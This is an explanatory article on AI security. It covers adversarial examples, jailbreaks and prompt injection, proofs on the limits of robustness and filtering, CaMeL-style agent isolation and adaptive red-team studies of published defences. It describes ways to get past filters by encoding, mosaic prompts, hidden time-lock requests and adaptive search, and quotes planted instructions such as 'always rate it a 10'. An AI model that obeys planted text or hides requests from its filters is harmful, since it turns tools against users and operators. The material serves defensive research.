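# How secure current AI systems are against hacking and adversarial examples

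## What is being attacked, and what "zero-secure" could mean

AI security is the branch of computer security that deals with how people make AI systems misbehave, steal them or turn them against their own users, and how operators try to stop this. Most current work concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Each model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. The developer trains it by repeatedly adjusting these weights until the model predicts the next word well across an enormous body of text. A second, much smaller round of training, called fine-tuning, gets the model to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse certain requests.

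Attackers can feed the model an input that leads it to a wrong or forbidden output, even though all the code runs as its programmers intended. They can also break into the servers, accounts and files around the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the same distinction. It covers attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning and leaves attacks on the hosting platform to ordinary cybersecurity. In practice the two overlap, because a model that an attacker has fooled may itself have access to somebody's mailbox.

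### The panda

The best-known attack on a model's behaviour is older than chatbots. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, classified correctly, and changed its pixel values by about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. A person sees no difference, but the network now confidently classified the picture as a gibbon (retold in Nature's *AI is vulnerable to attack. Can it ever be used safely?*, 2024). Szegedy and others had found the effect a little earlier, with a slower method.

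For each number in the image, the researchers computed whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's error, then shifted it in that direction by a fixed tiny amount, ε. Such small shifts can be enough because their effects add up. In a very simple model that multiplies each input number by a weight and sums the results, giving every shift the same sign as its weight changes the total by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of inputs. The total change therefore grows with n while each shift stays invisible, and a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 numbers. Random noise of the same size does very little because its effects mostly cancel out. Real networks are more complicated, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same method to work.

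An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong or forbidden output. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) compared adversarial examples to optical illusions for machines. Rescorla's primer for non-specialists, *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026), mentions physical ones, including spectacles that fool face recognition and a 3-D printed turtle that a classifier mistook for a rifle.

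### One request through a deployed assistant

The panda network was a bare model, whereas companies today deploy models with a good deal of other software around them. For example, a bookshop's AI assistant might be able to look up web pages, check the stock and send emails, and have instructions never to give away the ending of a detective novel. When a customer asks whether a new mystery is any good, roughly the following happens in a fully equipped system.

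1. An input filter reads the question. This is usually a classifier, a separate and often smaller model that blocks requests it judges harmful.
2. The model receives the question together with the shop's standing instructions (the system prompt) and a list of the tools it may use. Markers separate the parts, but they arrive as one stream of text.
3. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor may read that reasoning for signs of trouble.
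4. To look at the publisher's web page, the model writes a specially structured line. An ordinary program, which Rescorla calls the agent wrapper, recognises the line, fetches the page and hands its text back to the model, without necessarily telling the customer. This can repeat many times.
5. An output filter checks the answer before the customer sees it.

The customer can attack at the start by choosing his words. Whoever wrote the web page, or controls another document or service the assistant consults, can attack in the middle. Someone who planted text in the training data has attacked before the conversation began. An intruder on the shop's or the model provider's servers can bypass all five steps and read the emails directly.

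The filters are themselves models, so an attacker can fool them too. Engineers often defend stacking filters by comparing them to slices of Swiss cheese. *When Images Fool AI Models*, in Communications of the ACM, explains that every slice has holes, but one slice covers the holes in the next. That works only if the holes are in different places. If three filters each miss one attack in ten and fail independently, one attack in a thousand gets past all of them, but if they all miss the same attacks, one in ten still does. Vassilev and colleagues warn that detectors' failures may be correlated in this way with those of the models they monitor.

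All this machinery exists only where an operator runs it. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it at home and, as Rescorla points out, leave out the filters. The model's trained refusals remain, but they are stored in the weights, which the user can retrain.

### The vocabulary of attacks

A second customer in the shop asks the assistant for the forbidden ending, and it declines. He then asks it to play the murderer writing a confession, and it reveals the ending. He has found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past the measures meant to stop it from giving harmful help, which in this example means spoiling the mystery. A universal jailbreak would be a single reusable technique that extracted the ending of nearly every mystery in the shop. It is far more useful to an attacker, who has to find it only once.

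In a prompt injection, the customer is the victim. For example, the publisher hides an instruction in its web page for any AI that reads it to call the book a masterpiece. When the customer asks an innocent question, the assistant reads the page and replies with a rave review. Rescorla's example is an academic paper that opens with an instruction for AI reviewers to "always rate it a 10". Vassilev and colleagues use the term more broadly. They call the hidden kind indirect prompt injection, and call it direct when the user types text to override the operator's instructions.

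The attacker's knowledge matters as much as his goal. In a white-box attack, he has a copy of the model's weights and can calculate which changes to the input will push the output his way. This is how the panda image was made. In a black-box attack, he can only send inputs and read outputs, like any customer. Some attacks fall in between; for example, he might know the model's design but not its weights. A black-box attacker can also develop his attack on a similar model that he has, then try it on the real target. If it works there too, researchers call this transfer.

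A tester who runs the same two hundred phrasings against every shop's assistant is using a static attack. In an adaptive attack, the attacker changes his approach to suit the defence. For example, if the customer notices that the output filter blocks any answer containing the murderer's name, he asks for the murderer's occupation instead. Results against static attacks deserve much less trust than results against adaptive ones, because a defence that stops every item on an old list may work only against that list.

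The usual measure is the attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts that work or the share of forbidden requests on which at least one attempt works. The second can be much higher than the first, because models often answer the same prompt differently on different occasions and an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the attempts are independent, a hundred of them give about an 87% chance of at least one success.

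### How a model's weakness differs from a software bug

Ordinary software also has many security flaws. The clearest explanation of what is new with AI is David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025. It compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases. Programs query databases in a language called SQL. If a website pastes a visitor's text directly into a query, the visitor can type SQL and run commands on the database. The fix is to send the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. This removes the cause of the problem, and SQL injection has become rare on websites.

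A language model doesn't separate instructions from data. It processes both as text from which it predicts the next piece. Developers can mark the untrusted parts and train the model to give them less weight, which makes a successful injection less likely. David C thinks there is a good chance that nothing will ever eliminate prompt injection the way separated queries eliminate SQL injection. The Belfer Center at Harvard says that attacks on AI in general "are not bugs in code that can be fixed" and don't require hacking the target.

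*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) draws a closer parallel between attacks on AI systems and attacks on ordinary software. It compares the search for jailbreaks to the search for zero-days, which are software flaws the defender has never seen. It compares prompt injection to memory corruption, in which an attacker's data overwrites the internal workings of a program written in a language such as C. Decades of patching did not end memory corruption, but developers can eliminate it from a program by switching to a language that rules it out. On this account, safety fine-tuning is a late addition to a system designed without security in mind, and attackers will keep winning until the design changes, because creating a new jailbreak takes much less effort than creating a new defence.

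Software without AI in it also has many bugs. Williams-King and colleagues cite an estimate of 15 to 50 per thousand lines in average professional code. But software makers can lower that rate by spending more. The same paper reports that NASA got one application of 400,000 lines to about 0.01 bugs per thousand lines, at a cost of some $30 million a year. A programmer who finds a bug can usually tell which inputs trigger it and check that the fix covers them. Training a model against a jailbreak makes similar wordings less likely to work, but the developer doesn't know how much a wording can change before the training stops helping. Cryptographers can often prove that a scheme is secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues note that no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning methods.

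### Three things "zero-secure" could mean

The term "zero-secure", meaning without effective security, has no settled definition. Claims that AI is zero-secure mix at least three ideas: that attacks exist, that they are easy, and that they cause a total loss of security.

The mildest meaning of "zero-secure" is that for every system, at least one attack works. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) made roughly this claim about all machine-learning systems at the time. Some theorists, including Vassilev in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), offer proofs that certain limits on robustness are permanent.

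Saying that AI systems are easy to hack is a much stronger claim, because it means that an attacker with little skill or money reliably succeeds. Fortune's *AI security risks are in the spotlight* (2025) reported a similar warning from hackers at DEF CON, a large annual security conference, who found AI systems still far too easy to break into. "Too easy" is vague without specifying how much skill and time an attack takes and what share of attempts succeed. Outside testers have begun to measure how much an attack costs in dollars.

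Total loss means that a successful attack lets the attacker do everything the system can do, which depends on what the operator has connected to it. According to David C, a prompt injection can do as much damage as an attacker with direct access to the model's tools. If the bookshop's assistant can only talk, an attacker can get it to give away an ending, but if it can also issue refunds, the attacker can take the shop's money. Among other things, he recommends reducing a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading, so that an assistant going through strangers' emails can do no more than a stranger could. Rescorla reports that current best practice is to assume the model will misbehave and limit the damage. Even a complete jailbreak does not normally give attackers the model's weights, which they would have to steal from the servers.

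An expert can pick most front-door locks, but the locks still stop most burglars, and one who gets in may still face a safe in the bedroom. Similarly, a successful attack on an AI system can exist even though easy attacks fail and harder ones gain little. Other combinations also occur. A chatbot with no tools may be easy to fool but give an attacker access to nothing worth taking, while an agent with access to a company's payments might be fooled only once in a thousand attempts but lose all the money it can access when that happens.

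It also matters whether anyone would bother to carry out an attack. Nature reported in 2024 that one attack people had once feared, in which vandals subtly alter road signs to crash self-driving cars, had never happened outside the laboratory. Nicholas Frosst, who had worked on adversarial examples at Google, said that it would be simpler to take the stop sign down.

Each kind of evidence about AI security is more useful for assessing some of these three ideas than others. A mathematical proof can establish whether successful attacks exist for a whole class of systems, if its assumptions fit them, but it doesn't show how easy those attacks are unless it also bounds the attacker's effort. A successful laboratory attack shows that one particular defence has a hole. The people who find such holes are often experts, sometimes with access to the model's weights, so their success does not show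 that a novice could do the same. A hole may also exist even if they don't find it; Vassilev and colleagues caution that evaluations can miss what someone with more time, money or luck would find.

Transfer experiments mainly provide evidence about ease, because an attack that also works on related models takes almost no extra effort to reuse. Tests of deployed products come closest to measuring ease directly, because the testers face the real filters and can record the hours and money they spend. Their results hold only until the operator changes something or somebody finds a new technique. Records of attacks show what real criminals and spies found worth doing and what they got for it, but they undercount attacks because victims do not always notice or report them. For total loss, the most useful evidence is often an audit of which passwords the agent holds, which machines it can reach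 and who can copy the weights.

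## Mathematical arguments on whether models can be made robust

In a simple model that sums its weighted inputs and answers "panda" if the total is positive, the panda attack changes every input in the direction that does the most damage. This moves the total by ε × m × n, where ε is the size of each change, m is the size of the weights and n is the number of inputs. Changes of the same size in random directions typically move the total by only about ε × m × √n, so the attack is about √n times as effective. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 inputs, √n is about 388.

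Suppose m is 0.01, ε is 0.007 (its value for the panda) and the total for a picture is 5, which a standard logistic model converts into 99.3% confidence that the picture shows a panda. The worst change lowers the total by about 10.5, so the model now gives 99.6% confidence that the picture does not show a panda. Random noise of the same size moves the total by about 0.03. To move the total as far as the worst change does, noise would have to change each number by 388 brightness steps, which is impossible in an 8-bit file because it has only 256 levels.

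Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. It misread 1.6% of the ordinary digits and 99% of the altered ones, although people could still read them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a deep network does not behave like one linear model between a picture and its altered version. The network switched from one linear function to another more often in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. So the linear sum explains why an attack that needs little computation can work, but it does not accurately describe what happens inside a deep network.

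### Are adversarial examples inevitable?

Some mathematicians have tried to prove that every classifier is vulnerable to adversarial examples, however it is built. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin give a simple version of the argument in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*. They treat each picture as a point on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, where the right answer is A in the northern hemisphere and B in the southern. Unlike on a globe, almost every point on a high-dimensional sphere is close to the plane of the equator, because the squares of its n coordinates add up to 1 and so average only 1/n. With 150,528 dimensions, at least 99.7% of points lie within about 0.05 of that plane, so a small change is enough to move them across it.

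This proof applies even to a perfect classifier, but only because the push also changes the right answer. By contrast, people still see a panda in the altered panda picture, so that change crossed the network's boundary but not the true one. The proof also assumes that points are spread over the whole sphere, whereas photographs are a tiny part of all possible grids of pixels, most of which look like static.

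Other theorems in the survey rest on different assumptions, and several allow for robust networks. One shows that for any fixed network size, there is a dataset on which every accurate network of that size is easy to fool, but that a larger network can be both accurate and stable on the same data. Another shows that a fragile network and a robust one can both have perfect accuracy and almost identical weights, so a developer can't tell them apart by testing accuracy. Bastounis and colleagues also distinguish whether an attack exists from whether anyone can compute it. Of the twelve results in their table, seven come with a method for finding the attack. All twelve concern classifiers of the kind used for images, and the survey doesn't cover language models.

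Another explanation is that adversarial examples arise from patterns in the data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas and others (2019) altered pictures imperceptibly so that a network misclassified each one, for example labelling a dog as a cat, and then relabelled the pictures with the network's wrong answers. They trained a new network on these pictures alone. Every label looked wrong to a person, yet the new network did far better than chance on ordinary photographs with correct labels. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that correlate with real cats, though people don't notice them. Ilyas and others called such patterns non-robust features. These features are useful for prediction, but a tiny change can reverse them.

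If this is right, a network that learns everything useful in its data will also learn things that an attacker can use. Suppose a picture contains 10,000 faint clues, each leaning towards the right answer by 0.03, with random noise of standard deviation 1. One clue is right about 51% of the time, but the average of all of them is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts every clue by 0.06, a small change compared with the noise, makes the average wrong 99.9% of the time. The only defence is to ignore the clues, which loses the accuracy they gave. Bastounis and colleagues report that Tsipras and others (2019) proved this trade-off is unavoidable for one artificial kind of data, but nobody has shown that all real data are like this.

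### Training against the worst case

The usual defence, adversarial training, is to attack the model during training and teach it the right answers to the altered inputs. In symbols, the developer looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a picture, y its correct label, δ the attacker's change to the picture, and J the size of the model's error. The inner part finds the change within the limit ε that causes the largest error, and the outer part adjusts the weights to make that error small.

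Goodfellow and colleagues used a rough version of this on handwritten digits. Their fast attack fooled an ordinary network 89.4% of the time and an adversarially trained one 17.9% of the time. Networks trained on random noise instead were still fooled 86% to 90% of the time, as one would expect from the factor of √n. Adversarial training also slightly reduced the error on ordinary digits, from 0.94% to 0.84%. But when an attack fooled the adversarially trained network, its average confidence in the wrong answer was 81%.

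Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with the best attack they have, and a better attack may still succeed. The formula also needs a limit on what the attacker may do. For images, ε sets this limit, but a chatbot user can reword a request in any way, and no small distance covers all the wordings.

For some models it is possible to prove that no attack within a given distance works, including attacks not yet invented. If a network's scores can change by at most L for each unit of change in the picture, and the score for "panda" exceeds the score for "gibbon" by M, then no change smaller than M/(2L) can put "gibbon" ahead. Bastounis and colleagues give an upper limit for L, found by multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input. This product grows quickly with the number of layers. If each of 18 layers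 can double a change, the limit is 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, and the distance that can be proved safe is too small to be useful. Developers can force each layer to stretch its input less, but in some cases this necessarily makes the network less accurate.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) found a method that works better on large networks, called randomised smoothing. The system classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes a vote, which a small change to the original can shift only a little. They certified the correct answer for 49% of test photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, against any change with a length of up to 0.5, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes and brightness runs from 0 to 1. Carlini and others raised the figure to 71% in 2022. The method requires many runs of the network per picture and loses some accuracy. The certified changes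 are also very small. Changing every number in a 224 by 224 photograph by one brightness step, as in the panda attack, produces a change with a length of about 1.5, three times the certified limit.

### Behaviour that training makes rare

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known impossibility argument for language models. It treats a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and an ill-behaved part, where the ill-behaved part has a small probability α. Safety training lowers α but doesn't bring it to zero. Because the model continues whatever text it receives, a prompt in the style of the ill-behaved part raises the probability that the continuation will come from that part. Each further sentence in that style multiplies the odds by about e^β, where β measures how different the two parts are.

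From this they prove that a prompt of

(log 1/α + log 1/t + log 4) / β

sentences is enough to make the whole model behave as badly as its ill-behaved part, to within a margin t. The important thing about the formula is the logarithm. Wolf and colleagues' estimates for the Llama family of open-weight models put log 1/α between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. Even with the values that favour the defender most, where the bad behaviour has a probability of about one in ten trillion, seven sentences are enough for a margin of 0.1. Making the behaviour another million times rarer would add fewer than three.

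The same analysis covers some common defences. If the operator puts a well-behaved text at the start of every conversation, the attacker's prompt has to grow in proportion to the length of that text. If the system drafts a thousand answers and picks the best, the prompt has to grow by (log 1000) / β sentences, which is less than two even if β is only 5. Refusals help somewhat, because they become part of the conversation and count as evidence that the polite author is writing.

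The theorem assumes that the mixture describes the model well. The ill-behaved part must stay ill-behaved whatever the prompt, and the two parts must remain distinguishable with each new sentence. The theorem covers only a model with fixed weights, not the filters around it. It doesn't apply if training removes a behaviour altogether, though it is hard to see how a developer could check that the behaviour's probability is zero rather than one in ten trillion.

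Wolf and colleagues prove that a bad prompt exists and also give a recipe for writing one, which is to take text from the ill-behaved part of the model. An attacker can't extract that part from a real model, so for their experiment they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to be disagreeable and fed its sentences to the original. The theory predicted that the original would become disagreeable too after about three sentences, and it roughly did. This takes little work for anyone who can fine-tune an open-weight model. However, the behaviours they tested, disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, take no special knowledge, so the experiment is weak evidence about how much work it takes to get expert help with a weapon out of a model protected by filters.

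### What filters can miss

An operator who can't trust the model might rely on filters instead. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, give several reasons why no filter can catch everything. One comes from Rice's theorem, a result in computer science which implies that no program can decide, for every other program, whether it will do some forbidden thing. No filter can therefore tell malicious code from harmless code in every case. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, because it assumes unlimited memory, but they point out that detecting viruses is still hard in practice.

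Their next argument does apply to short texts and real machines. Suppose that a user asks the model to encode its answer, and that the filter sees only the encoded answer. Any harmless text stands for a forbidden one in some code, so a filter that has to stop forbidden text in every code the user might know must block either everything or nothing. This assumes that the model can encode its answer correctly, which is easier if it can run programs. Glukhov and colleagues say that the result does not hold for filters that look at both sides of the conversation.

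Checking both sides of the conversation doesn't help against what the paper calls mosaic prompts, in which the user splits a forbidden task into innocent parts and asks for each in a separate conversation. The paper's example is ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Its individual functions can be harmless, and a filter that checks one of them has no information about what the user will combine it with. In the extreme case, where the bookshop's assistant can say only "yes" or "no", a customer can still find out who the murderer is by playing twenty questions. A user can extract text the same way, one bit per question, although a page of 1,000 characters at eight bits each would take 8,000 questions.

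An attack exists here too, but its difficulty varies widely. A person who splits up a task has to know its parts and how they fit together, and Glukhov and colleagues concede that he may then learn little that is new. A competent programmer could assemble ransomware this way, but a beginner might not know what to ask for. They conclude that operators should treat this as an ordinary computer security problem by controlling access and monitoring what users do. Such monitoring would probably detect a customer who asked 8,000 strange questions.

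*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) examines filters that have much less computing power than the models they guard. This is the normal arrangement, because a filter as large as the model would double the computing power needed and would itself need a guard. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which takes a long time to solve but very little time to create. The solver must square a number t times in a row, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large number N. The only known shortcut requires knowing the two primes that multiply to N, which the attacker knows because he chose them.

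He uses the puzzle's solution as the key to encrypt a forbidden request, so that it looks like a series of coin tosses. He then uses these tosses to choose the words of an innocent message. Any program that writes text chooses at random among likely next words, so this message looks the same to the filter as any other. The model recovers the tosses from the words, takes the time to solve the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. If time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe, a filter that runs for much less time than t can't distinguish such messages from innocent ones.

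The attack takes very little effort, but it works only on a model that looks for hidden puzzles in its prompts and obeys the instructions inside them. Ball and colleagues prove that such a model could exist, though they acknowledge that it may be contrived. No filter can therefore protect every possible model, but an operator only needs one that protects their own. Ball and colleagues reply that flaws that looked equally artificial have led to real thefts, such as that of more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum in 2016. Even without the theorem, their worry about weak filters seems reasonable, since a large model may understand a cipher or a rare language that a small filter can't read.

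They also prove a result about output filters that holds even when the filter is more powerful than the model. But that proof is even more contrived, because the harm itself depends on a puzzle hidden in the text.

Ball and colleagues conclude that safety can't come from filters that have no access to the model's internals. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes a filter with that access in *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*. A low-compute detector reads the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes suspicious conversations to a stronger classifier. The proofs about weak filters don't cover this design, but it could still be insecure.

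### Limiting what an agent can do

With prompt injection, a designer can get a guarantee by restricting what a fooled model can cause, rather than by trying to make the model robust. The leading example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and others at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues describe it in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), one language model sees only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the steps to take. Another model reads the untrusted material but has no tools. An ordinary program then carries out the steps, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks the operator's rules before every use of a tool.

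Suppose a customer asks the bookshop's assistant to summarise a publisher's web page and email him the summary. The plan has three steps: fetch the page, summarise it, and email the summary to the customer. If the page contains a hidden instruction to email the shop's customer list to a stranger, the model that reads it may be completely fooled, but that model can't send emails, and the plan has no step for sending the list. Untrusted text can affect which of the planned branches the program takes, but it can't add a new one. This holds for every wording of the attack, so an attacker gains nothing by trying more wordings.

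CaMeL's guarantee covers the AI's actions but not the accuracy of what it writes. If a web page tells any AI that reads it to call a book a masterpiece, a customer may still get a rave review. CaMeL also treats the user's instructions as trusted, so it doesn't stop jailbreaks.

CaMeL's protection does not automatically extend to groups of agents either. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applications from a database in which they had planted an instruction. The coordinating agent never acted on the instruction, but it pasted the summary containing it into a request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers propose passing instructions and untrusted data between agents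 through separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the extension. The 0.2% figure shows that few of the benchmark's attacks exploited the gap between agents, but an attacker who knew about the gap could target it.

Researchers disagree about how much such designs reduce an agent's usefulness. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits CaMeL with stopping nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test for agents, with comparable task performance. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), agents with guarantees of this kind compare poorly with less strictly protected ones when judged only by completed tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that their extension reduced usefulness, but only modestly for the strongest models. Much probably depends on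 the task. Summarising a page is easy to plan in advance, whereas "read my manager's email and do what she asks" is not, because the steps are in the untrusted text. A simpler rule is that an assistant should drop to the privileges of whoever wrote the text it is reading, but The Record reports that the rule's author admitted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

### What officials and developers concede

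In his December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C doubts that anything will ever eliminate prompt injection. He writes that some risk will remain whatever product a company buys, so a language model may be a poor choice for a system that can't tolerate that risk. He recommends fixed limits on what the system can do, and cites the CaMeL paper as one of the first major publications on this approach. He also thinks attackers will usually need several tries to refine an attack, which gives an operator who logs failed tool calls a chance to catch them early.

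Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, published on 30 June 2026, similarly concedes that it is "probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust" to jailbreaks. The company compares this to software, which is never free of vulnerabilities. It expects people to find many minor jailbreaks of its model Fable 5, which unblock requests that were unlikely to do harm, and some narrow ones that unblock a specific harmful behaviour. It says it aims to make successful jailbreaks difficult and to find the serious ones before criminals do.

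Both statements are expert judgements, and neither rests on a theorem. They support the mildest meaning of "zero-secure", that some attack will always exist. They don't show that attacks are easy, since Anthropic says that its classifiers make attacks require a lot of resources and David C expects attackers to need several tries. They also don't imply a total loss of security, because how much is lost depends on the tools and data that the operator has given the model.

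## Laboratory attacks on published defences

Designers of defences for image classifiers used to test them against existing attacks, find that they held, and publish them at leading conferences. Other researchers would then adapt the attacks and break the defences. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods of detecting adversarial examples. A year later, they and Athalye showed that some defences only hid the gradient, which an attacker uses to work out how to change each pixel. Images that fooled the network still existed, and an attacker could find them by estimating the gradient another way. Tramèr, Carlini and others broke a further set of defences in 2020.

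In 2023 Zou and others published GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), an automated attack on language models. It adds a short suffix to a forbidden request and keeps swapping the suffix's tokens, the word fragments that a model reads, for others that make a compliant answer more likely. The suffix tends to look like gibberish, and some suffixes also worked on other models. Tokens can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can, so the gradient is only a rough guide and the program has to test a great many swaps. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, put the number at 500 rounds of 512 queries, or 256,000 queries, for a suffix of 20 tokens. They add that human experts routinely do better by experimenting with wordings.

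The automated attacks were weak, so defences were easy to overrate. Many designers tested their defences on fixed lists of old jailbreaks, or ran GCG without adapting it to the defence, and reported that almost every attack failed.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

Nasr and colleagues, many of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one.

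Some defences only change the prompt. Spotlighting puts special markers around text the model should trust. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, so the bookshop's assistant would read the customer's question again after the publisher's web page. RPO adds a passage that a program has optimised to make the model refuse harmful requests. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign fine-tune the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters outside the model.

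Data Sentinel and MELON rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel tells a detector model to repeat a secret word and ignore the incoming text. If the detector fails to repeat the word, it has probably followed instructions in the text instead. MELON runs an agent twice, replacing the user's request with a harmless one the second time. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the untrusted text must have prompted it.

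Every attack in the study proposes an input, scores the result, keeps what works and tries again. The gradient attack was GCG, which the researchers used only on RPO. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model without safety training writes an attack, receives the target's response and a score, and repeats this for five rounds. Training then adjusts the attacking model's weights so that it writes more of what scored well. The search attack keeps a pool of candidates, which one language model rewrites and another grades from 1 to 10. For the human attack, the researchers held an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

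None of the 12 defences held. Reinforcement learning beat RPO in 98% of cases and Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel in every case. MetaSecAlign's designers had reported that 2% of static attacks succeeded, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. The table shows how the other seven defences, which protect agents from prompt injection, did on AgentDojo, the standard test on which CaMeL did well. The figures for ordinary tasks completed are from the whole test, while the attack figures are from 80 selected cases. The static attack is AgentDojo's own standard message, and the adaptive attack is the search, with at most 800 queries per case.

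| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Static attack succeeds (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Adaptive attack succeeds (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Adaptive attack succeeds (GPT-5 Mini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI Detector | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
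| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, but the search succeeded in three cases out of four. Static testing alone would therefore have made the model look perfectly secure. PIGuard did best with Gemini, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed by almost half. The successful searches were usually short. With no defence, the median number of queries to the first success was 13 for Gemini and 58 for GPT-5 Mini, and the highest median for any combination of model and defence was 110.

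The attack worked better with knowledge of the defence, but it often succeeded without it. Against MELON on the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, it succeeded 76% of the time with no information about the defence and 95% of the time when the researchers gave it the design. With the design, it wrote messages that misled the agent in the real run but not in MELON's second run.

The researchers left out CaMeL and similar designs because these guarantee that the attacks fail in most of the study's scenarios. They object that such designs suit only some tasks and make agents noticeably less useful. The study is therefore strong evidence against defences that try to make a model recognise attacks, but not against those that limit what a fooled model can do.

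People did better than the search on the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both attempted. At least one participant succeeded on each combination, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. This comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them could try a combination that the search attempted only once. Three participants tried all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

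Most individual attempts failed, however. In the challenge that used Prompt Sandwiching, 12% of submissions fooled one version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 0.2% to 0.3% fooled GPT-5 Mini. At 0.2%, an attacker needs about 500 attempts for one success. The competition's success rate is therefore 100% when measured by the share of systems that somebody beat, but can be as low as 0.2% when measured by the share of attempts that worked.

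### Classifiers built for one job

Most of the filters in that study were small classifiers meant to catch any kind of prompt injection. Anthropic has built larger ones for the narrower purpose of stopping jailbreaks that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They are the best evidence so far that a defence can withstand people who are paid to break it.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, started from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. It permits explaining high-school chemistry, for example, and forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training wrote requests and answers on both kinds of subject. The researchers had these translated, paraphrased and rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks, then fine-tuned two language models on the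 results. One reads what the user sends, and the other reads the answer as the main model writes it. After every token, the second model estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, so it can cut the answer off partway.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype of its constitutional classifiers, offering up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would get all ten forbidden questions answered. About 183 took part actively, spending an estimated 4,720 hours. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, even though an answer needed only half the detail that an unprotected model gives. One report seemed to show a success, but this was due to a fault in the surrounding software, which could send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. The prototype was unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic.

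Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger, was disappointed that the contest looked only for universal jailbreaks, since one that answered only some of the questions would also expose a worrying gap. He has a point, because nine reports contained answers to more than six questions with half the detail an unprotected model gives. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, no report had more than five. They also think many of the successes exploited the grading, either by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless or by producing very long answers that gained points through their length.

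A later version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers was practical to run. It refused an extra 0.38% of conversations, an increase within sampling error, and needed 23.7% more computation. It cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Those attacks did not adapt to the defence, so the public challenge that Anthropic held in February 2025 was a better test.

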